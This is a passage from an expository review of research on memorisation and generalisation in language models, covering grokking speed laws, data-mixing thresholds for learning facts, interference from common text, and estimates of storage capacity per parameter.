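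Their results depend on how full the dataset would make the model. For this they define the capacity fraction:

f = K / (0.785 × N)

K is the number of bits needed to store the answers if they were random, N is the number of parameters, and 0.785 is the number of bits that each parameter stored in their own capacity test. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training questions. A random answer could be any of 115 symbols, which takes log2(115) = 6.85 bits, so K is about 43,300 bits. A model with 55,000 parameters could just hold that, and would have f = 1. (The 0.785 comes from models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and the fraction assumes that it also applies to models a hundred times larger.)

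When Song and Ye plotted memorising time against f, the points for different primes and model sizes fell roughly on one curve:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs

For p = 113, this gives 37 epochs at f = 0.1, a model with about 550,000 parameters, and about 3,100 epochs at f = 0.5, a model with about 110,000. So a model a fifth as large takes about 85 times as long to memorise. This would explain what Tirumala and colleagues saw, because the same text takes up a smaller fraction of a larger model.

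The formula underestimates how long memorising takes near f = 0.5. The main runs stopped at 5,000 epochs, and the averages exclude the slow runs that had not finished by then. Two longer runs at f = 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, but the formula predicts about 2,700. At f = 0.56, neither of two models finished within 30,000 epochs. A model can therefore have nearly twice the capacity it needs and still memorise extremely slowly.

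The exponential may come from interference between items. All the items share the same parameters, so an update that stores one item disturbs the others, and the model has to repair them. Suppose that protecting each stored item cancels a fraction c/N of an update. With n items stored, the fraction of the update that survives is

(1 − c/N)^n ≈ e^(−nc/N)

and the time to finish grows as e^(nc/N). Since n/N is proportional to f for a given kind of item, this has the right form. Song and Ye did not measure c. A plausible guess at it gives an exponent between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted value, but they made this comparison after they had seen the fit.

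### Why small models with room to memorise generalise at once

Generalising also gets faster with size, but more gradually. Song and Ye's fit for it is

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10^8 × p^(−0.452) × N^(−1.11) epochs

Doubling the number of parameters slightly more than halves this time. For a model at f = 0.5, the same doubling halves f, which cuts memorising time by a factor of 16 according to the first formula. Memorising therefore takes much longer than generalising in small models, but catches up as models grow.

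The smallest models learn neither the training questions nor the rule within the time allowed. For several primes, the smallest models that learn both have slightly fewer parameters than they would need to store the answers as if they were random, so they must have found something more compact than a table of answers.

Somewhat larger models could store the table, but they generalise before they memorise it. A model with 113,512 parameters at p = 113 has room for about twice the table. It took over 10,000 epochs to memorise random symbols, but by the fitted law it should generalise in about 230. Once it can use the rule, it also gets the training questions right, so there is almost no error left to drive memorising. This is how Song and Ye explain the early generalising, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed storage budget.

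In still larger models, memorising becomes fast enough to happen before generalising. One run at p = 113 used a model with about 554,000 parameters, five times as many. It passed 99% accuracy on the training questions at around epoch 55 and on new questions at around epoch 95. This delay is an example of grokking, though it is far shorter than the one that made grokking famous.

### How well the crossing point predicts grokking

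If the race account is right, grokking should begin at the model size where the two times cross. Song and Ye defined the start of grokking as the smallest model in which all ten runs reached 99% on the training questions before they reached 98% on new ones. Across the ten primes, the model sizes at the crossing and at the start of grokking had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically started at a size with 32% fewer parameters than the crossing.

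The correlation is strong, but it rests on ten points, and both quantities rise with the prime. For division, the crossing predicted the start of grokking better than storage capacity alone did. For addition and multiplication, adding the crossing to a prediction based on capacity did not detectably improve it, although each of those comparisons had only six cases. Changing the number of layers left too few usable cases for a test.

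The definition of grokking is also broad, because a delay of one epoch is enough. At p = 113, every run of a model with about 146,000 parameters counted as grokking, but the shortest delay was three epochs. This model needed about 800 epochs to memorise random symbols, and by the fitted law it should generalise in about 175. In the run with the shortest delay, it was probably learning the rule throughout and was slightly more accurate on its training examples. It is very unlikely to have memorised the table first and learned the rule three epochs later. Counting such short delays may be one reason why grokking seems to start before the memorisation and generalisation times cross.

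Another problem is dropout, a setting that randomly switches off part of a network during training. Song and Ye left it on when they scored training accuracy but turned it off for accuracy on new questions. Scoring the random-symbol runs with dropout off makes memorising look two to fourteen times faster, with the largest difference in the smallest models. The speeds of memorising and generalising would then cross at a smaller model size, so the range of sizes in which generalising is faster depends partly on how speed is measured.

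### The predicted limit near p = 168

The fitted laws also give a new prediction, which is a better test of the theory. They imply that for large enough primes, no model of any size should grok reliably. As a model grows, f approaches zero and memorising time levels off at a few epochs, while generalising time keeps falling. Memorising is therefore faster than generalising only over a middle range of sizes. A larger prime makes the table larger, which slows memorising and narrows that range until it disappears.

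For this calculation Song and Ye used a steeper memorising law, fitted to models with f above 0.22: T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5 f). Setting the two times equal, taking logarithms and writing x for 15.5 f gives

x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime, and falls as the prime rises. The left side is never less than 0.99, its value at x = 1.11. Once R(p) drops below that, the equation has no solution and the two curves never meet. This happens at p ≈ 167.9, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. The last crossing would be in a model with about 1.8 million parameters at f = 0.07, well outside the range of the fit.

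The researchers then trained models on primes up to 199. Above 168, all ten runs grokked at three model sizes for p = 173 and at one size each for 181 and 191. No tested size grokked in all ten runs for 193, 197 or 199. The region of reliable grokking shrank roughly as predicted, but it did not end sharply at 168. At p = 197, one model size still had a short delay in eight of ten runs. When Song and Ye timed both processes directly at these larger primes, the curves still crossed at every prime they tested from 173 to 197, although the fitted laws had implied that they would not.

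Changing the amount of data gave more convincing support. At p = 197, grokking became reliable again when the model trained on 40% of the questions instead of half, starting at about 760,000 parameters. With 25% of the questions, it started at about 107,000 parameters. The race account predicts a shift in this direction, because a smaller table is quicker to memorise and Power and colleagues had already found that less data makes the rule slower to learn.

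### Memorising speeds up with practice

Song and Ye train every model from scratch, so their memorising times may not apply to a model that has already memorised a great deal. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, show that earlier memorising makes a large difference to how quickly a model memorises. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits and trained transformers to predict each next digit. The frequencies of the sequences followed Zipf's law, a pattern common in natural language. The second most common sequence appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Over a full run of their 12-layer models, this works out to about 4.2 million presentations of the most common sequence and about 42 of the rarest.

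A sequence counted as memorised when the model got 90% of its digits right. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger models also memorised faster, as they do with ordinary text, even though the digits contained no language for them to learn faster. Nguyen and colleagues point out that extra parameters explain why a model can hold more, but not why each update should store more.

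The researchers' explanation is that the models learn how to memorise. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to be memorised, and in the 12-layer models a sequence ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many. Models see rare sequences mostly later in training, so by then they must have been storing more from each presentation. From these figures, the researchers estimate that the speed of memorising grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The growth follows much the same curve at every model size, but continues for longer in larger models.

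They tested this by replacing all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation.

A transformer layer has attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (the MLP layer), which processes the result at each position. After training on the second set, the one-layer models had forgotten the first. But when the researchers restored the old feed-forward block and kept the new attention heads, the model could again recall the first set at better than chance. The feed-forward block therefore held much of what the model knew about particular sequences.

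The attention heads had learned a more general skill, telling sequences apart. Each head read from a fixed set of positions in every sequence and passed on the information there. More than 80% of the time, a simple classifier could identify from the heads' output which of 1,000 new sequences the model was reading. The more accurate the classifier was, the more accurately a copy of the model learned new sequences when only its feed-forward block was trained. Models with attention switched off throughout could not learn the sequences at all.

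This division of labour is probably not strict, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store facts without any feed-forward layers.

These results complicate the idea of a race, because the attention heads learned something that applies to new sequences, which is a kind of generalising, and this made memorising faster. A language model already trained on billions of tokens may need far fewer exposures to store a new fact than an untrained model of the same size. How far this holds for real text is uncertain, because in Nguyen and colleagues' data memorising did not have to compete with learning language.

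### Does a birth date have anything to race against?

The main objection to applying this account to facts is that a birth date, unlike division, has no rule to learn. A model that has learned a million birthdays still cannot work out the next person's. Its generalising time on such facts is infinite, so memorising is faster at any model size. Only the account's claim about memorising speed still applies, and that speed depends on how much of the model's capacity the facts take up.

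However, the model's ability to find a rule matters as well as the rule's presence.

Power and colleagues' models never generalised on one of the formulas they tried, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the answers. The formula determines every answer, but the data was "effectively random" to those models.

Memorising and generalising can also race when the answers are random, if the model has another way to get them. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave thousands of items one of two labels at random. They showed a small transformer 100 labelled items and asked for the label of one of them. The model could store the labels in its parameters, or it could learn to find the item in the list and copy its label, which also works for new items. It memorised when the whole dataset had far fewer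 than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy when the dataset had far more.

The part of the network that memorised had room for all the labels, even with 50,000 items, but it took longer to store more of them. A storage limit therefore does not explain this result. If the model learned to copy before it finished memorising, copying removed most of the error and memorising became very slow; otherwise, it never learned to copy. Nguyen and Reddy used the measured memorising speeds to predict that the switching point would grow as the length of the list to the power 1.43, and they measured 1.41. They do not rule out that storage limits decide the outcome in other networks.

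Something similar could happen with birth dates. If an article gives a person's birth date at the top and repeats it further down, a model can predict the second mention by copying the first, so training on the second mention does little to make the model store the date.

Other facts can be inferred from facts about something else, as the city of work can be from the employer in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. With a million people and 263 employers, each employer has about 3,800 staff. One pass through the biographies therefore includes each person's city once, but each pairing of employer and city about 3,800 times. The model should learn the general pattern well before the individual cities, even if it has room to store every person's city separately. If there were only ten people, each at a different company, the pattern would have no such advantage. The idea of a race may also apply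 to conclusions that combine two stored facts, since models can learn to draw them long after they have learned the facts.

Many regularities only partly determine a fact. Suppose a surname narrows a person's birthplace from 200 equally likely cities to 20. A model that learns this pattern saves 3.3 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city, but it still has to memorise the other 4.3. Generalising, however fast, therefore reduces how much the model has to memorise but doesn't replace memorising.

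With such mixtures, a model with spare capacity can both memorise and generalise, so the race need not have one winner. It can learn that staff work where their company is based, for example, and also remember when each of them was born. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random, without telling the learner which are which. The simplest model studied, a linear one, could not do well on both at once. Some models with many more parameters could recall the random labels almost perfectly and still apply the rule well to new cases. The analysis covers only the end of training, so it does not show whether memorising or generalising comes first.

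## The view that the training mixture decides which facts are stored

The storage and race accounts both treat a set of facts more or less on its own, but most of the text that trains a language model is about something else. In the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open models, web pages make up over 95% of the tokens and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. On the third account, a fact competes with this other text for room in the model. Controlled experiments give good evidence that a fact's share of the text matters, as well as the number of times it appears, but it is less clear why.

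### Biographies in web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies like Anya's into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They trained models from Pythia, an open family built for research, on these mixtures. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each person had five attributes, and the wording changed each time a biography appeared. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training tokens that came from biographies. To test recall, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact answers as correct, a test on which guessing would score 0.44%.

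They first varied the size of the model. With 320,000 people and a mixing ratio of 10, 20, 30 or 40%, they trained models of up to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, about four times what the Chinchilla ratio gives for the largest model. At each mixing ratio, recall stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%. That size was larger at lower mixing ratios.

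Raising the mixing ratio had a similar effect on a model of fixed size. With 70 million parameters, recall was no better than guessing at ratios up to 20%. Averaged over three runs, it was 0.8% at 25%, 7% at 30%, 28% at 35% and 58% at 45%. The change was more abrupt in a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million people to learn, which recalled almost nothing at a ratio of 30% but 80% of the facts at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a jump, though in much shorter runs with only 20,000 and 10,000 people.

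The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain the sudden change. Exact-match scoring can make gradual learning look sudden because it gives no credit for nearly right answers, whereas the loss gives partial credit.

### The same exposures, different recall

Within each experiment, these runs were the same length, so a lower mixing ratio also meant fewer exposures per person. The models might just have needed more training. To check this, Gu and colleagues trained 70-million-parameter models for longer at lower ratios, so that each model saw the biographies equally often. They also extended one run at a ratio of 20% to 512 billion tokens. The exposures in the table are calculated from the size of the dataset, at about 100 tokens per biography.

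| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per person | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

After 400 exposures, a model could know nearly everything about these people or nothing at all, depending on how much web text it had read in between. Even 3,000 exposures did not help at the lowest ratio. (The 410-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing at 20% after a run four times as long, but that came to only about 200 exposures.)

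Above a mixing ratio (r) of 40%, the number of steps a model needed to reach a given level of recall grew roughly in line with 1/r, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as the researchers predicted from an exponential curve fitted to higher ratios. The pattern held across three batch sizes and three learning rates, though learning was slower at the lowest rate. Although doubling the batch size doubles the number of biographies in each step, recall depended on how often a biography appeared per token of text.

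### The biographies would have fitted

These models had enough capacity to store all the biographies, so their failure had another cause. Each biography contains about 55 bits (15 for the birth date, 31 for the other attributes and 9 for the name), which makes 17.5 million bits for all 320,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits, eight times as much.

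The smallest Pythia models could hold all the biographies, even if the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back are not counted. About 19 million of their 70 million parameters lie outside those tables, and these could store 38 million bits, about twice what the biographies need. The run at a ratio of 80% is more direct evidence that the models are large enough, since a model of the same size learned most of the facts.

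So the model had enough capacity to store the biographies. But FineWeb-Edu has over a trillion tokens, and their patterns and facts would fill a model of this size many times over. Anything the model stores about Gracie Tessa Howell therefore takes up capacity that it could have used to predict web pages better.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by treating a trained model as an optimal solution to a knapsack problem. In this account, the model has too little capacity to store everything, so it stores the information that lowers the average loss most for each bit it takes up.

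Suppose the model can hold M bits, and gives m of them to the biographies and the rest to web text. The biographies contain H bits in total. Within the biographies, each fact comes up with probability p, so every bit stored about a fact lowers the loss there by p. This return is constant until the model has stored everything. Web text gives diminishing returns, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If loss on web text follows a power law in the bits available, as it does in the Chinchilla formula, the total loss is

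L(m) = r × p × (H − m) + (1 − r) × A × (M − m)^(−α) + constant

where A and α describe the web text. Moving the first bit from web text to biographies gains r × p and costs (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1). It is worth doing only if

r × p > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1)

The left side is the frequency of a single fact in the whole training text. The right side is the value of the last bit of capacity given to web text, which falls as the model grows. Below the threshold, an ideal learner stores nothing about any of these people. Just above it, another bit is worth more for biographies than for web text, so all further capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. Storing the biographies of all 320,000 people takes 17.5 million bits, or about 9 million parameters at 2 bits each. On a graph that runs from 14 million to 410 million parameters, a rise over so small a range looks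 like a jump.

When r is small, the condition gives a threshold frequency, the lowest frequency at which a model of a given size will learn a fact:

f ~ 1/M^(α+1)

The exponent is more than 1, so a model twice the size can learn facts less than half as common. Facts with the same frequency cross the threshold together, which is why recall jumps. If the biographies are the only training data, no other data competes with them, and the amount stored grows smoothly with model size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

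### Testing the exponent

To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies in the same training text. The most common group appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest, and the biographies made up 1% of the training tokens. For each model, the threshold was the frequency of the most common group with recall below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152.

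The prediction used only the web text. Loss on FineWeb-Edu fell as a power law in model size with α = 0.283, which gives a predicted threshold exponent of 1 + α = 1.283. With that exponent, a model ten times as large would learn facts 19 times rarer, compared with 14 times rarer under the measured exponent.

The agreement is encouraging because the prediction used no information about the biographies. But 1.152 is almost as close to 1 as it is to 1.283. An exponent of 1 would mean that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size, which many theories could explain. A single fitted slope without a margin of error cannot rule out an exponent of 1.

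The researchers also looked for thresholds in released models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They did not know how often each fact came up in training, so they used the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article as a stand-in. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular facts. The trend in each family was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic graph, though the slopes differed between families. The researchers used the trend to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

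### Rules have thresholds too

The knapsack argument applies to anything that lowers the loss, including rules. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points to a collection of mathematical web pages, which they then mixed with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy jumped with model size and with the mixing ratio, as it had for biographies. In a typical run at a ratio of 40%, training covered under 5% of the 99 million possible problems, but the model solved 60% of new ones, so it must have learned a method.

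A second exercise, finding the largest of 30 numbers, has 10^60 possible problems. At a ratio of 50%, a 70-million-parameter model got 60% of new problems right after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, and there was again a jump.

On this view, memorising and generalising follow the same principle. A model stores a rule or a birth date if it improves predictions enough for the capacity it takes up. A rule usually improves them more per bit because it helps with many examples.

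### Teaching fewer facts, or shorter ones

If frequency decides what a model learns, a model may learn more from fewer facts. When the facts take up a fixed share of the training tokens, removing half the people doubles how often each remaining person appears. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, using a mixing ratio of 20% and 32 billion training tokens.

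| People kept | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those the researchers left out of training. If so, a model trained on a quarter of the people could not score much above 25%, and it learned nearly everything it was shown. The best result came from keeping just over half of the people. When the researchers kept slightly more, every person fell below the threshold and the model learned almost nobody.

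By the knapsack formula, a threshold between 720,000 and 800,000 people at a ratio of 20% means that the full set needs a ratio of about 29 to 31%. That fits the earlier runs, which failed at 30% and succeeded at 40%. (So would a rule that each person needs 80 to 90 exposures in a run of this length.)

The losses on web text fit the theory less well. If the biographies take up capacity that web text would otherwise use, loss on web text should rise when the model learns them. With all 1.28 million people, the model learned nothing about them, and its web loss was 2.668. With 640,000, it learned most of them, and its web loss rose to 2.688. But with 800,000, it learned almost nothing and its web loss was also 2.688, so something besides the capacity used by biographies must have raised it.

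The other remedy keeps every fact and shortens the text. The researchers took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each, and added bare lists of name, birth date and occupation. They then trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model further, with this material making up 10% of the tokens. Because the lists are short, adding them makes each fact appear more often within the same 10%. Lists equal to a tenth of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At three tenths, the frequency tripled and the model learned about 20 times as many. Dropping half the people instead gave a fourfold gain. The test question was worded differently from both the articles and the lists, so the gain was not just in reciting the lists.

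### Overwriting between appearances

The knapsack argument describes where an ideal learner would end up, but it does not explain how a real model, which changes its parameters a little at each step, loses a fact it has seen 3,000 times. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that a small model learns a little from a rare item, but updates from common text overwrite this before the item appears again. In their account, a larger model retains enough of it to build on.

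They worked this out first for small networks trained on a mixture of regression tasks, in which the network has to estimate numbers from an input. Each task depends on its own set of features of the input, some more important than others. All the tasks share one layer of limited width, and a layer of width N can keep only N features. The theory gives each feature a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

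A network with room for N features reaches its lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up half the examples and another makes up 1%, and that feature importance in both tasks falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.056 and so on, with 0.0102 for the seventh and 0.0078 for the eighth. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks eighth overall. A network with room for seven features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even though it could easily have learned that task if trained on it alone. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks, wider networks learned rarer tasks, but training ten times longer did not lower the networks' loss.

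So far this is the knapsack rule again. What Huang and colleagues add is an account of the updates. They prove that the common tasks can push on the shared layer with a strength of at most

2 × √(u × δ)

where u is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the part of those tasks that the network has not yet captured. A wide network can capture nearly all of the common tasks, so δ shrinks and they stop pushing. In a narrow one they never stop, because there is always more of them to learn.

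To observe forgetting directly, the researchers withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then gave the network all the missed examples in one batch. This changed the gaps between examples but not the task's overall frequency. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next. Wide networks forgot less and improved from batch to batch. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more.

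They then looked for the same pattern in language models, training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text, each using 100 tokens picked at random. The tasks were modular addition and comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

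Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. They also did better on pairs held out of training, so they had learned the tasks themselves, not just the examples. Spacing mattered here too. For the comparison task, loss was higher with 100 examples every 100 batches than with one example in every batch, although the total was the same. Short gaps made almost no difference.

Neither task is a set of facts in the usual sense, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about facts such as birthdays. The comparison task is closer to one than it seems, because the order of the 100 tokens is arbitrary and the model has to store it, which takes about 525 bits. The model can then work out how any pair compares.

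The direct evidence of interference is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in it. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged almost exactly zero. In a 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. They interpret this as random collisions between the task and everything else. But a positive average means that the updates from ordinary text pointed, on average, towards improving the task, so the case for harm depends on how much the similarity varied.

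### An ideal learner or a forgetful one

Both explanations usually predict that a model learns common and useful facts first, and that a larger model also learns rarer and less useful ones. They differ on timing. What an ideal learner stores depends only on how often a fact appears overall. The spacing experiments show that for real models the length of the gaps between appearances also matters, so the knapsack argument cannot be the full explanation.

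Interference also better explains why Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies slowed the learning of useful ones. Each junk person was far rarer than a useful person, so a model that used its capacity ideally would have lost nothing by leaving the junk out. A real model still updates on every junk biography in its training data. When the junk repeated the same few people, the model could learn them, and after that they caused few updates and did little harm.

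The mechanism could also explain the results of Gu and colleagues' long runs. Each biography appeared about once every 150 steps at a mixing ratio of 20%, and about once every 40 steps at 80%. If a 70-million-parameter model loses what it learned about a person during 150 steps of mostly web text, it has to start again at each exposure, so 3,000 exposures are no better than a few. Nobody has measured this forgetting in those runs, so the explanation remains a guess.

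The knapsack argument still has the advantage of quantifying how the threshold should change with model size. Huang and colleagues' account of interference does not yet do this for language models. They present it as complementary to other accounts, such as the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

The explanations also imply different remedies. On the knapsack view, only using a larger model or making a fact more frequent in the training data will help the model store it. If forgetting is the problem, spreading the fact's appearances evenly through training should also help, as should bringing them closer together for a while and testing the model before it forgets.

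### Released models

The link between frequency and recall in released models was known before either explanation was proposed. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that count. Within the BLOOM family, it also rose linearly with the logarithm of model size.

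Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and used an automated service to check whether the references existed. (One of the researchers co-founded the service. In a check by human reviewers, it never passed an invented reference as real.) Each answer got a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

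score = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of equal size had scores that differed by up to 0.23.

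The individual answers fit the idea of a threshold that falls as models grow. Among the real references that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the larger model recalled more obscure work. A 1-billion-parameter Llama produced nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

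The formula agrees with Gu and colleagues' result if the frequency of a typical fact grows only as S to the power 0.4. Slower growth is plausible because S counts works on a topic, and a new paper mostly adds new facts to a field without repeating the old ones. If frequency instead grew in proportion to S, the two results would disagree. Under the formula, a model ten times as large could keep the same score on topics about 1,600 times rarer, while Gu and colleagues' measured exponent would allow only 14 times. Smith and colleagues assume a power below 1 but could not measure it, so their data neither support nor count against the predicted exponent.

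Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, could count facts more directly, because they chose 24 models with known training text. They took 12,671 facts, such as where companies have their headquarters, and searched the text for documents that mention the subject, the value or both. Their predictor starts from

I = P(s, o) × log2 [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

where P(s) and P(o) are the shares of documents that mention the subject and the value, and P(s, o) is the share that mention both. The second factor rewards a pair that occurs together more often than chance would explain. Suppose that, in a million documents, a company and its home city appear together in 100, and the city appears in 1,000. If the company appears in 1,000 documents, the logarithm is 6.6. If it appears in 10,000, the logarithm is 3.3 and I is half as large. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Apple,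 a word that turns up in so many contexts that its headquarters should be harder to learn than NVIDIA's.

They rescale I to lie between 0 and 1, then raise it to the power 1 + 1/log2(N), where N is the number of parameters. For models with more than a billion parameters, the result predicts accuracy with an R² above 0.7, better than a simple count of documents that mention both. This is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. In an early version of the work, the researchers averaged accuracy over groups of facts with similar scores before fitting the line, and averages are easier to predict than single facts. Also, the power falls only from 1.033 at a billion parameters to 1.027 at 100 billion, so model size hardly affects the prediction, and the formula mostly captures which facts a given model will know.

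These correlations cannot show that frequency or size causes recall. Smith and colleagues point out that newer models tend to have better training data as well as more parameters. Common facts may also be easier to guess. Kandpal and colleagues provide some direct evidence, at least for frequency. They retrained a model after deleting the documents relevant to some of their questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

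Studies of released models also cannot determine whether a fact's number of exposures or its share of the training text matters more. A fact that appears in more documents has more of both, and only controlled runs like those in Gu and colleagues' equal-exposure test can separate them. The smooth rise in recall is consistent with sharp thresholds. A topic or trivia quiz contains facts of many frequencies, and if each fact crosses its threshold at a different model size, average recall will rise gradually.

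## Whether storage grows in proportion to parameters

The storage and mixture accounts both depend on how much a model can hold, which most estimates assume is proportional to its number of parameters. Measurements from a 2026 study are some of the best evidence for this when every parameter is counted. The study itself disputes proportional storage and reports that a slightly wider transformer can store many times as many facts, but that claim depends on leaving the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, out of the parameter count. The number of bits stored per parameter still differs several-fold between experiments.

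### Why the measured figures differ

| Study | What the models stored | How the researchers scored it | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | Bits saved on the whole string | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and attributes | 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | One random label per short input | Bits saved on the label | 0.785 |
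| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 binary digits | 90% of digits right | 0.5 to 1 |

Architecture accounts for some of the spread. With the data and scoring held fixed, Morris and colleagues measured between 2.86 and 4.23 bits per parameter, depending on the model's depth, width and numerical precision. Widening a one-layer model from 32 to 256 dimensions lowered the figure from 4.23 to 3.12, but the same change to a two-layer model made little difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that very small models had slightly more capacity when they used one table for both input and output tokens instead of two.

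A pass mark can also overstate or understate how much a model has stored. A model that gets 90% of a string's 100 binary digits right, with errors that could fall anywhere, passes the test but may have stored as little as 53 bits of the string. At 80% it fails, though it may still have stored 28 bits.

Training length has a large effect when the dataset is big. One of Morris and colleagues' models stored only a little over half as much from 8 million strings as from smaller sets. At their usual settings, it would have trained on each string about 256 times. This shortfall doesn't lower their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, because they used the highest total across all dataset sizes. Nguyen and colleagues' models trained on their rarest strings only about 42 times, which may be one reason for their low figure.

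The data may also matter because a model has to tell items apart before it can attach anything to them, and this probably takes up some capacity. A random string of 64 tokens contains 704 bits, but a single random label contains only about 7, so telling items apart would take up more capacity per bit stored when the data are labels.

### Random facts and the width of the model

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Amirhossein Basareh and colleagues at Purdue University looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a dataset. Each fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), but a program chose the object at random. Each entity and relation was a single token. Given the subject and relation, the model had to rank the correct object first.

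The main experiment used three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities, which gave 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the narrowest one-layer GPT-2-style model that got every fact right for 50 steps in a row. (A model's width, d, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.) They started at a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then closed in on the smallest width that worked. They repeated this search for 120 combinations of training settings per dataset, each with three random seeds. Every training step used the whole dataset, so a run could expose the model to each fact up to 40,000 times.

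The required width grew very slowly, from an average of 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. For large datasets, doubling the number of facts adds only about 2 to the width. The researchers tested each candidate curve by comparing its errors with the scatter between seeds. The test rejected a power law, though it could not do so with datasets of 6,240 facts or fewer.

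A one-layer model of this design with width d has 12d² + 15d parameters outside the embedding table. Across the experiment, that number rose 25-fold while the number of facts rose more than 1,100-fold. Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, and that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier measurements implied.

Adding layers helped less. At a width of 8, models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers could memorise 730, 1,580, 2,560, 3,290 and 4,850 facts respectively. The 16-layer model could memorise less than seven times as many facts as the one-layer model. Deeper models also used more of the fixed training budget before they succeeded, so the researchers think these models might memorise more with longer training.

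### Counting every parameter

Each entity has its own row in the embedding table, with d adjustable numbers in it. With n entities and m relations, the whole model has

(n + m) × d + 12d² + 15d

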